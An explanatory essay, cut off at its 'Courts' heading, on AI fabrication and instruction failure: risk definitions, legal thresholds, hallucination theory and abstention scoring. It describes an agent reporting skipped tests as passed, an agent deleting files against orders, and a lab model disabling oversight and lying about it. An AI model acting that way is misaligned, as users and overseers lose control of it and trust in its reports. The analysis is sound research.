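# AI systems that ignore instructions and fabricate content: the harm they do, and whether it is a catastrophic or existential risk

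## What the failures are, and what makes a risk catastrophic or existential

A language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time by computing which piece is likely to come next. It learns to do this from patterns in an enormous body of writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models, and people use them to answer questions, draft letters, summarise records and write software. An agent is a language model with tools that let it act as well as write, such as by editing files, sending email or calling other services over the internet. Almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI systems in daily life, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science guided by over 100 independent experts.

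These AI systems are useful but unreliable. They state false things as fact and act against their users' instructions. Some people consider these the ordinary faults of a young technology, while others see a danger to very large numbers of people or to humanity as a whole. Much of the disagreement is about evidence, but a good part of it comes from how terms are defined. "Catastrophic" and "systemic" each have several definitions, and the same accident can meet one definition but fall short of the threshold in another by a factor of more than 100,000.

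### Fabrication and instruction failure

Fabrication, also commonly called "hallucination" or "confabulation", is a false statement, source or record that a model produces and presents as fact. Suppose a student asks for three papers on shift work and sleep. The model returns two real papers and a third that does not exist, with plausible authors, journal and page numbers. All three references look alike, so the student can identify the false one only by looking them up.

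The definition of fabrication concerns the output and how the model presents it, so it can be applied without knowing what happens inside the model. A short story about events that never happened is not a fabrication, because the user asked for fiction. Outdated information is a fabrication if the model presents it as current. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes outdated information about events as "hallucination", along with legal briefs that cite non-existent precedent.

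Instruction failure means that a model or agent does not do what it was told, or does what it was told not to do, without an attacker causing it. Suppose an office manager asks an agent to list the old files in a shared folder and to delete nothing until she has checked the list. The agent makes the list, then deletes the files before she has checked it. Deletion was outside the authorization scope, which is the set of actions a user has allowed an agent to take. Users nearly always state this scope in ordinary language, so its limits can be unclear, but in this example the manager explicitly ruled out deleting the files before she had checked the list.

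The two failures can occur together. If an agent is told to run a set of software tests but skips them and reports that they passed, it has both ignored an instruction and fabricated a record. Both are also common in routine office work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test designed by OpenAI, had professionals compare the work of AI models with that of human experts on realistic tasks from 44 occupations. When Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 lost the comparison, the most frequent reason was that they had not fully followed the instructions. Gemini and Grok often promised files but did not supply them, or ignored the reference data. GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting, and every model sometimes hallucinated data or miscalculated. All these models date from 2025 and have since had successors.

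Several related behaviours fall outside both definitions, and lying is the hardest of them to distinguish from fabrication. A liar believes a statement is false and makes it in order to mislead, while fabrication requires neither the belief nor the intent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines deception by its effects, as behaviour that "systematically" produces false beliefs in others, and the word "systematically" is mainly what separates it from fabrication. The invented paper on shift work serves no purpose. In a laboratory case from the same report, however, researchers gave a model a goal to achieve "at all costs", and it disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what it had done when they confronted it. Those statements fit a purpose. An observer who saw only the false statement could hardly tell whether it was deception or fabrication,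 and this becomes a serious difficulty in arguments about loss of control.

Refusals are easier to distinguish from these failures. A model that openly declines a request also hasn't followed the instruction, but the user knows this and can go elsewhere. Developers usually train models to refuse deliberately. Human misuse is easier still to distinguish because the system does what the user wants, as when a fraudster asks for a hundred fake reviews and gets them.

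Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or database, and an agent that reads them acts on them against its user's wishes. The user sees the same result as in an instruction failure, but a hostile person caused it, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats these attacks separately from unintended reliability failures.

It defines reliability broadly, as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intended. Unreliability in this sense includes bad arithmetic, misclassifying images when the lighting changes, and groups of agents mismanaging a shared resource. It also includes fabrication and failure to follow instructions, which together make up unreliability in the narrower sense.

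### Scope and recoverability

"Risk" is a slippery word even before anyone puts "existential" in front of it. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, finds at least four uses in the literature: an unwanted event that may happen, the cause of such an event, the probability of the event, and that probability multiplied by the size of the loss. Her illustration of the multiplied form concerns fabrication. If a model gives wrong medical advice in 1% of consultations and the average liability claim costs $500,000, then

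expected cost = 0.01 × $500,000 = $5,000 per consultation.

The figures only illustrate the method. A hospital facing such a sum could compare it with the cost of a human doctor's errors, insure against it, or decline to buy the tool. The calculation is much less useful when the loss is the end of humanity, because nobody has a price for that or a record of past cases. Bostrom (2013) argues in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that on many theories of value, even a relatively small reduction in existential risk has enormous expected value. It therefore matters whether unreliability is an ordinary harm or an existential risk. The importance of an ordinary harm depends on how often it happens and how much damage each case does, but even a very small probability of existential catastrophe may justify a very large effort.

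Bostrom, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, defines an existential risk as one that threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or a permanent and drastic loss of that life's potential. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord refers to humanity rather than intelligent life in general. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether by extinction or by a decline from which it could never recover. He also requires "a single decisive event". Kasirzadeh disputes this condition because she thinks many smaller disruptions could add up to the same result.

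Neither definition specifies a death toll. A plague that killed half of everyone alive would meet neither definition if the survivors could rebuild, while a collapse into permanent tyranny could meet both with far fewer deaths.

In their 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Milan Ćirković offered a rough threshold for the level below existential risk. They count a disaster with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses, such as an influenza pandemic, as a global catastrophe, even if some region of the world escapes it. A disaster with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage, such as a major earthquake, is too small. They don't specify where the threshold falls between the two.

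These levels differ in scope, meaning how many people the harm reaches and whether it reaches people not yet born, and in whether recovery is possible. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, describes a grid of Bostrom's that classifies risks by scope and intensity. In it, existential risks are "transgenerational" in scope, affecting every generation that could come to exist, and "terminal" in intensity. Kasirzadeh observes that writers on AI usually distinguish existential risks from social ones in much the same way, by how far the harm extends and whether a civilisation could recover from it.

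| Level of harm | Scope | Recovery | Rough size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harm | A person, a firm, an institution, or many of these separately | Society absorbs the loss | No threshold |
| Catastrophe in California's SB 53 | The victims of one incident | Society recovers | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
| Global catastrophe | Much of the world | Humanity recovers, perhaps slowly | 10 million deaths or $10 trillion is enough; 10,000 deaths or $10 billion is too little |
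| Existential catastrophe | All of humanity, future generations included | None | No threshold |

In this table, "recovery" means that society recovers, even if some of the people harmed do not. The table therefore classes a patient's death from a wrong dose as "ordinary", though that is a cold word for it.

A failure can also be global in scope and still be recoverable. If a payment network failed across the whole world for an afternoon, the world could fully recover by evening. A fault in an AI model with hundreds of millions of users already has close to global reach. Anyone who argues that fabrication is an existential risk can therefore establish scope fairly easily. The harder task is to explain why people would be unable to notice the errors, correct them and carry on.

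### How laws and official reports classify unreliability

Governments have had to choose definitions that a company can apply, so theirs are more specific than the philosophers' and set much lower thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, is the clearest example. The law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), concerns "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Bostrom and Ćirković's clear case of a global catastrophe involves 200,000 times as many deaths.

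Size alone does not suffice. The harm must arise "from a single incident", and in that incident the model must be doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help in the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
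- evading the control of its developer or user.

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk does not list fabrication separately. In the findings at the start of the bill, the legislature names malfunctions as well as malicious uses as sources of catastrophic risk, but its examples are hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and the definition stays close to them. The choice of crimes also suggests that the definition was not written with fabrication in mind. It includes murder and assault but omits negligent killing, even though negligence is the closer human equivalent of an AI making up a dose.

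Instruction failure comes closer to meeting SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk. An agent that ignores an order to stop and ruins a billion dollars' worth of records has arguably evaded its user's control, but one could equally say that it malfunctioned. SB 53 defines "property" to include intangible property, but it doesn't define "evading" or "control", so a regulator or a court will have to decide.

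The law also sets a lower threshold for reporting. Developers of frontier models must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, and one kind of such incident is a loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. One injured person is enough, since the minimum of 50 victims does not apply. How many failures to follow instructions this covers again depends on what "loss of control" means.

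The European Union's AI Act instead uses the term "systemic risk", which Article 3(65) defines by three conditions. The risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale to businesses and people further down the value chain. The definition sets no casualty figure and does not require the harm to be irreversible or to come from a single incident. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

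The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how a company should apply this. The European Commission describes it as a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared to help companies comply with the Act. The part for the most advanced models is available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. An appendix lists ten "propensities" of models that may be sources of systemic risk, including a tendency to "hallucinate", to produce misinformation or to obscure sources of information; a lack of performance reliability; and misalignment with human intent. The list clearly covers fabrication, and it covers instruction failure at least under reliability.

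A separate list in the same appendix names four risks that every signatory must treat as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber operations; and harmful manipulation. Neither fabrication nor poor reliability is among them. The Code thus treats hallucination as a risk only in the second of Kasirzadeh's senses, as a cause that can contribute to a systemic risk.

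Signatories must also look for further systemic risks, and the Code's suggested places to look include major accidents, critical infrastructure and public health. A developer could in principle list "fabricated medical advice at scale", but the risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and old and weak models fabricate too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that hallucinations have generally become less likely as systems improved. The experts who chaired the drafting of the chapter asked the Commission to confirm that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities, and they expected the duties to fall on some 5 to 15 companies.

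One argument against the narrow reading is that people hand over dosing or bookkeeping to a model only once it is good enough to trust, so the harm from its remaining errors arrives only with capable models. The Code gives this some support, because it counts wide reach, cascading effects and damage that is hard to reverse among the characteristics that contribute to systemic risk. On the wording alone, the narrow reading still looks stronger for most ordinary cases of fabrication, since capability is an essential condition and those characteristics are only contributing ones.

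The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has no legal force and sets no thresholds. It divides AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, using "systemic" in yet another sense, to cover effects on labour markets and human autonomy. Under malfunctions, it has adjacent sections on reliability and loss of control. Both concern systems that depart from what people wanted, but the report explicitly distinguishes the two, and by more than degree.

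The report defines loss of control as one or more AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with regaining control being extremely costly or impossible. A system would need much greater capabilities, a tendency to use them against oversight, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. The report treats current reliability failures as a different problem and lists their harms as physical or psychological injury, financial loss, damaged reputations and legal liability. It notes that some experts take human extinction seriously as an outcome of loss of control, while others find such outcomes implausible. It judges that current systems lack the necessary capabilities, based on evidence published before December 2025.

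The categories overlap more than the headings suggest. The report notes that a system whose aims conflict with its developers' might provide false information or conceal undesirable actions. From the text alone, such an output could look like a fabrication. The report also sets aside a slower, "passive" loss of control, in which people gradually lose control by relying on AI for too many decisions. It covers part of this under human autonomy. Unreliable systems could matter a good deal in that scenario even if none of them resisted people.

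### "Catastrophic" as a grade for one bad answer

Engineers and testers often use "catastrophic" far more loosely. In the GDPval study, for example, Patwardhan and colleagues took the tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to a human expert and asked other experts in the same occupation to grade how bad each losing answer was. An answer was "catastrophic" if using it in real life would be harmful or dangerously wrong. Their examples are insulting a customer, giving a wrong diagnosis, recommending fraud, and giving advice that would cause physical harm.

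About 3% of the losing answers received that grade. GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons and so lost at most 61%, which means that less than 2% of all its answers were catastrophic. About another 26% of the losing answers were bad and unfit for use but not dangerous, and the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". These figures can help a manager decide whether to check a model's work, but they cannot support any claim about catastrophic risk in SB 53's sense, let alone Bostrom's, because the grade covers failures such as insulting a customer, which harm only the business. A more serious matter arises in the study's analysis of savings, where the estimates of the time and money that models save leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which can be disproportionately high in some fields.

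### One case against every definition

A hypothetical case illustrates the differences. A company builds a dosing assistant on a frontier model and sells it to hospitals. When doctors ask it for a drug dose, it occasionally fabricates one and cites a guideline that does not exist. Over a year, fabricated doses seriously injure 60 patients in separate incidents at various hospitals, but nobody dies. Then a pharmacist notices the pattern and the hospitals withdraw the tool.

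| Definition | Does the case meet it? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | No | Humanity's prospects stay as they were |
| Global catastrophe | No | 60 injuries fall far below even the figure that is too small to count |
| Catastrophic risk in SB 53 | Almost certainly not | There are more than 50 victims, but no obvious single incident and none of the three listed kinds of conduct |
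| Systemic risk in the EU AI Act | Doubtful | The harm is to health and spread through many hospitals, but weaker models fabricate doses too |
| The Code's four specified risks | No | The case involves no weapon, cyberattack, manipulation or loss of control |
| Reliability failure | Yes | The tool did not function as its developer or users intended |
| Loss of control | No | The hospitals could switch the tool off, and did |
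| "Catastrophic" as a grade for one answer | Yes, 60 times | Each dose was dangerously wrong |

The case meets SB 53's threshold for injuries but is still not a catastrophic risk under that law. A lawyer could reasonably argue that one defective release of the software is one incident with 60 victims, as one contaminated batch of a drug would be, since the law does not define "incident". But the model did nothing on the law's list. It gave a wrong number to a doctor, who then acted on it. A tool that seriously injured 60,000 patients this way over a year would still pose no catastrophic risk under California's definition, although malpractice and product liability law would apply to its makers.

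The European answer is uncertain for a different reason. The classification depends on whether fabricated doses are "specific" to the underlying model's most advanced capabilities, and reasonable readers could disagree about that. The Code's safety chapter binds the developer of that model, not the company that built the dosing assistant. But the developer is supposed to consider the software into which others may reasonably be expected to integrate its model, so it should consider hospital use.

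In a variant of this case, the company turns the assistant into an agent and connects it to infusion pumps, with an instruction to change no dose until a pharmacist has confirmed it. One night the agent changes the doses in one hospital without waiting, and 60 patients suffer the same injuries as before. This is an instruction failure that injures more than 50 people in a single incident, with no person acting between the model and the harm. The model has arguably evaded its user's control, and the case may well fall within California's definition of a catastrophe, although the number of injured people has not changed. The variant makes no difference under Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, because the hospital can disconnect the pumps in the morning.

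## Why language models fabricate content and ignore instructions

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to give the date only if it knew. They asked three times and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai was born in autumn, so the model fabricated all three dates, and it broke the instruction each time by giving one.

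Researchers understand why language models fabricate content better than why they ignore instructions. A mathematical theory explains why models make up people's birthdays, but critics dispute how widely it applies. Explanations of why models ignore instructions are less unified, and rest on how the systems work and a small number of experiments.

### How error-free text can still produce errors

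Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and the result is called a base model. In post-training, developers adjust the base model to answer questions, follow instructions and avoid bad output. Kalai and colleagues, three from OpenAI and one from the Georgia Institute of Technology, explain fabrication separately for each stage.

Some errors from the first stage arise because the internet is full of falsehoods and the model repeats them. But Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model would still make errors if every sentence in its training text were true. Their proof is a reduction, which means that it shows one problem to be at least as hard as another. In this case, it shows that generating only valid statements is at least as hard as classifying statements as valid or invalid, a problem whose difficulty is already well understood.

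The reduction goes as follows:

1. Take all the plausible statements on some subject and divide them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The training text contains only statements from V.
2. Make up a test in which half the items come from the same source as the training text and half are errors picked at random.
3. Use the language model as a judge. It assigns a probability to every statement, so count a statement as "valid" if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors.
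4. Compare how often this judge is wrong with how often the model generates errors when it writes freely.

The result is a lower bound:

error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of real text those statements make up. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

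The factor of 2 comes from the two ways the judge can go wrong. If it accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice the error's weight of 1/(2|E|) in the test. If it rejects valid statements, the model gives each of them very little probability. But a calibrated model must give the low-probability statements as a group about the same total probability as they have in real text. The valid ones can make up only a little of that total, so the rest goes to errors.

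A birthday illustrates this. Suppose the training text never mentions when a woman called Anna was born, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one. Half the items in the test are the right date, which makes the judge wrong half the time. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero and the formula gives

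error rate ≥ 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0 ≈ 99.7%.

Anyone guessing among 365 dates would be wrong just as often. Spelling, by contrast, follows patterns that a model can learn, so the judge is nearly always right about it and the bound is close to zero. This is consistent with how rarely language models misspell words.

### Facts that appear once

Researchers can estimate how much is missing from a training set by counting the facts that appear in it exactly once. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the sightings in a birdwatcher's notebook are of species she has seen only once, roughly a fifth of her future sightings will be of species new to her. Likewise, if many birthdays appear only once in the training text, perhaps in an obituary, many others probably don't appear at all.

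Kalai and colleagues turn this into a bound for arbitrary facts, meaning facts that follow no pattern. If s is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once and N is the number of training examples, then with at least 99% probability

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

In their summary, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should fabricate on at least 20% of birthday facts. That figure leaves out the correction terms, which matter when the training set is small. With δ at zero and 364 wrong dates for each person, the lower bound is about 18% for 100 million training examples and about 8% for one million. They also prove that a calibrated model can have an error rate as low as roughly s, so the bound could not be much higher.

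Models also fabricate answers to questions that don't depend on arbitrary facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has only one, even though counting letters follows a simple pattern. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to a poor representation, since models process text in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of letters. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, spelled the word out first and counted correctly.

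Invented references fit this explanation less well. Publications are mentioned on personal web pages, in CVs and in other papers, so few should appear only once in the training data, yet invented references are among the best-known fabrications. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed version of this work published in *Nature* in 2026, acknowledges the problem. It suggests that a neural network simply stores titles less reliably than a database does. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

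### Why guessing survives later training

The theorem applies to calibrated models, and developers don't have to keep a model calibrated. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never fabricate if it answered a fixed list of questions, used a calculator for arithmetic, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. They therefore regard fabrication as inevitable "only for base models". Post-training could teach a model to abstain, and to some extent it does.

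Kalai and colleagues blame the tests for the fabrication that remains. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade answers this way. The tenth gives partial credit for "I don't know", though possibly less than for a fair answer containing a fabrication. Developers use such scores to choose their data, training methods and the versions they release, so models that guess have an advantage at every step.

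Adding a few special tests for fabrication would not fix this, in their view, as long as the main leaderboards reward guessing. They propose instead that ordinary tests deduct points for wrong answers and state the deduction in the question. For a confidence threshold t, the penalty is t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" scores 0. The average score for a guess is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper gives it as 2, a slip that the *Nature* version corrects.) A guess with a 50% chance of being right then scores 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 on average.

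| Chance of being right | Average score for guessing, no penalty | Average score for guessing, penalty of 3 | Better choice with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 | "I don't know" |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 | "I don't know" |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | Answer |

OpenAI's blog post about the research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, often declined to answer, while o4-mini almost never did. The last two rows below apply the proposed penalties to OpenAI's percentages.

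| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than the newer model but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. This is good evidence that accuracy is misleading as a headline figure. It is weaker evidence about causes, because the two models differ in more than how often they abstain. The newer model was also wrong more often than right when it answered, so with either penalty, always answering "I don't know" would have scored higher than both models. However, neither model was told of any penalty.

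OpenAI concludes that fabrication is not inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain". Some questions have no answer that anyone could find, so OpenAI doesn't claim that models could answer everything correctly.

The *Nature* version includes an experiment with four more capable models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers added a simple safeguard in which each model answered a question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. The safeguard cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who cared about the leaderboard would have left it out. With a penalty of 1 for errors, however, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. When the researchers stated the penalty in the question, all four models abstained more as it rose, but not nearly enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored worse at penalties of 3 and 9 than a model that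 never answers.

### What models register about their own knowledge

The proposal assumes that something inside a model distinguishes what it has learned from what it hasn't. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) deny this in *Incentives or Ontology?*, arguing that a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, represents only associations between words. They argue that it cannot register that a fact is missing, so it has to continue the text with something that fits. On their view, better scoring could change how often a model guesses but could not remove the cause of fabrication, and "I don't know" is just another learned phrase.

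Their remedy is an external program, the "Licensing Oracle", that checks each claim against a structured database and blocks any answer it can't confirm. They report that it prevented all false answers in their tests. The program is useful where such a database exists, but it does little to refute Kalai and colleagues, who describe a similar device, a calculator with a list of answers. Its success doesn't prove that a model can't learn to abstain without an outside check.

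Studies of models' internal activity also count against the strong version of their claim. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into many simpler patterns, and found patterns that indicate whether the model recognises a name. By changing these patterns, they could make the model refuse to answer questions about people it recognised, or invent details about unknown people when it would otherwise have refused. The patterns came from the base model but also affected refusals in the chat version, which suggests that post-training repurposed an existing mechanism.

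Later evidence supports this. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) cites 2026 work by Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues in which a model's internal confidence predicted when it would abstain and, in one model, caused it to abstain. If "I don't know" were only a stock phrase, models would presumably use it as often on questions they can answer as on those they can't. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tests this on several reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. In all sixteen combinations of model and dataset, the models abstained more often on questions they had previously got wrong than on those they had got right.

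So models do have some signal of when they lack information, but a model can recognise a person's name without having a particular fact about that person. Its training data may include a good deal about Adam Kalai's research but not his birthday, and recognising his name could then make the model more likely to invent a date.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) argues that the weakness of this signal is the main obstacle. It distinguishes calibration from discrimination, which is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. Researchers usually measure discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly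 chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect. Yona and colleagues find that published values for realistic factual questions are mostly between 0.70 and 0.85.

They simulated how many right answers a model would lose by using a signal like this to decide when to abstain. The model started with an error rate of 25% and a discrimination score of 0.71. Cutting its error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of its right answers. With a score of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible only at 0.95 or more, far above anything in the studies they reviewed. A company that sells a question-answering product has an obvious reason not to accept such losses, even if every leaderboard adopted the penalties.

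Yona and colleagues would rather have models express doubt. They count only confident errors as hallucinations, so a wrong date offered as a guess would not count. This view fits the definition of fabrication as something a model presents as fact. But the approach depends on users noticing the hedge, and it does nothing about errors the model makes with full confidence.

It remains unclear how much fabrication comes from bad incentives and how much from models' limited ability to detect their own errors. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and incentives as causes but do not separate them by experiment. The theorem about base models and the arithmetic of guessing both hold under their assumptions. But better scoring would largely solve the problem only if models' internal signal of their own errors were stronger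 than most measurements suggest.

### Why an instruction does not bind a model

A language model receives instructions as text, in the same stream as the user's documents, the results of earlier actions and its own previous output, and all of this together determines which words are likely to come next. Developers train models to give instructions a lot of weight, which usually works but doesn't guarantee that a model will follow them. Telling an agent "do not delete anything" makes it less likely to try, whereas denying it permission to delete files in the file system makes every attempt fail, whatever the agent has read or written.

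The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is an instruction, so tests of it also measure how well models apply a stated rule. Moon tested this on twelve versions of small, openly available models, each with 3 to 8 billion adjustable parameters. The prompt told the model to abstain if its chance of being correct was below a given threshold. Raising that threshold from 50% to 90% should make a model abstain more, but without further instructions, the models abstained slightly less.

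Moon then added one line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". At a threshold of 75%, this raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. The models responded strongly to the mention of abstaining but barely to the threshold that was supposed to determine when they abstained. Taken alone, the 91% rate could be mistaken for very cautious obedience to the rule.

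The models largely ignored the threshold even when Moon told them how likely their answer was to be correct, so uncertainty about their own knowledge cannot explain why they ignored it. For instance, Moon told a model that its answer had a 70% probability of being correct and asked whether to give it. A model that followed the rule would give the answer at a threshold of 50% and withhold it at 90%. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037.

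These models are small, whereas the four frontier models in the *Nature* experiment did abstain more as the penalty rose. But the frontier models still answered far too often, so the difference may well be one of degree. Larger models can also abstain too often. Moon cites Kumaran and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when its instructed threshold was only 10%.

Moon also tried moving the threshold out of the prompt and into a separate program, which released an answer only if an estimate of the model's confidence exceeded the threshold. Because ordinary code enforced the threshold, raising it could never lead to more answers. But the quality of the decisions still depended on the estimate. When Moon calibrated the estimate on one set of questions and applied it to another, the results at a 75% threshold were worse than with the simple "I abstain" line.

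**Competition with the task.** A restriction that a user places on an agent can conflict with the task, and the scoring argument suggests that the agent will tend to put the task first. SWE-bench, one of the nine right-or-wrong benchmarks in the review by Kalai and colleagues, has models repair faults in software and counts a repair as successful if it passes a set of tests. Stopping to ask a question earns nothing. If developers reward agents in training only for finished work, an agent that pauses for permission scores 0 and one that carries on may score 1, just as with guessing. Kalai and colleagues do not apply their argument to ignored restrictions, so this is an inference, but the arithmetic is the same. With a penalty of 3 points for exceeding its authorization, an agent would gain on average by proceeding only if it was more than 75% likely to be authorized.

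The idea of competition has some experimental support. Moon describes a 2025 study by Cheng-Kuang Wu and colleagues in which models had to decide whether to answer a question. They made better decisions when the researchers posed that decision on its own, or split the work into answering, estimating confidence and weighing the stakes, than when the models had to do everything at once. Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which longer reasoning increased fabrication or made models less willing to abstain. They interpret this as a result of training that favours completing a line of reasoning over stopping. All of these experiments tested question answering, and an agent that edits files for six hours may behave differently.

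**Instructions lost in summaries.** A model can process only a limited amount of text at a time, and a long job can produce more than that. Many agents therefore have a model summarise the earlier part of the session, then continue from the summary. If the summary leaves out "delete nothing until I have checked the list", the agent may start deleting because the instruction is no longer in the text it is working from. Restrictions are easy to lose this way because summaries tend to focus on what has happened and what remains to be done, and a restriction that nobody has yet broken doesn't fit either category.

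Each additional summary also increases the chance that an instruction is lost. If each summary had a hypothetical 98% chance of preserving a particular restriction, independent of the others, the restriction would have about a 67% chance (0.98^20) of surviving 20 summaries. Real systems can avoid this problem by storing instructions separately and reinserting them after each summary. This preserves the wording of the instructions, but not the explanations the user gave along the way.

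**Ambiguity.** People rarely state the limits of a task completely. "Tidy up the shared folder" might permit deleting duplicates, or only moving files into subfolders. A human assistant would know that the finance team needs its old drafts, or would ask. Kalai and colleagues exclude cases like this from their definition of error because nobody could identify the mistake from the question and answer alone. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones. Many disputes about what an agent was allowed to do are similar. When the instruction supports both readings, whether the agent failed depends on what the user meant.

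Clearer wording helps with ambiguity but does not fix the other causes. Moon's rule specified an exact percentage, and the models still did not apply it.

### What an agent's confession is worth

When an agent does something it was told not to do, the user often asks it why. An agent that deleted a folder it was told to keep might reply that it saw the instruction, ignored it because it was too eager to finish, and understands how serious this is. Such a reply reads like a first-hand account, and people tend to treat it as an explanation.

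The model produces its apology and explanation in the same way as any other text. By that point the session contains the instruction, the deletion and an angry question, so an apology with a reason attached is a very likely continuation. Unless the model wrote out its reasoning at the time, it has no written record of why it chose to delete the files, so it composes a reason that fits the session. For example, the real cause may have been that a summary had dropped the instruction. If the user has just quoted the instruction back in full, a confession of having "ignored" it would fit the conversation but be wrong. The wording of the question also affects the answer, and "Why did you panic?" makes an explanation about panic more likely.

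A model's confession can still be accurate about what happened, which the user can check against the log of actions. It may also contain some information about why it happened, since models have partial signals about their own states, but reports based on those signals are unreliable. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* reports that a model's stated confidence has more to do with how committed it is to an answer than with whether the answer is right.

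Manas Joglekar and colleagues trained models to confess in 2025. Yona and colleagues report that the models learned to admit intentional safety violations, but that this did not carry over to admitting fabrication. Their explanation is that a model cannot report an error it does not represent internally. If they are right, the absence of a confession is only weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

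Experiments are a better guide to causes than the agent's own explanation. An investigator can restore the session to the point just before the deletion, run it many times, and then repeat the runs with the instruction moved, reworded or restored to the summary. If restoring it reduces deletions from 30 in 100 runs to 1, its absence from the summary was very probably the cause. Moon's study similarly varied the threshold and counted the answers, without asking any model to explain itself.

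## Harm done so far by fabricated content

Courts provide the best public record of the harm from fabrication. A legal brief has to cite earlier decisions, the other side has a reason to look them up, and judges publish their findings. Medicine, consulting and science have no comparable routine, so the evidence there comes from scandals, experiments and searches for references to sources that don't exist.

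### Courts

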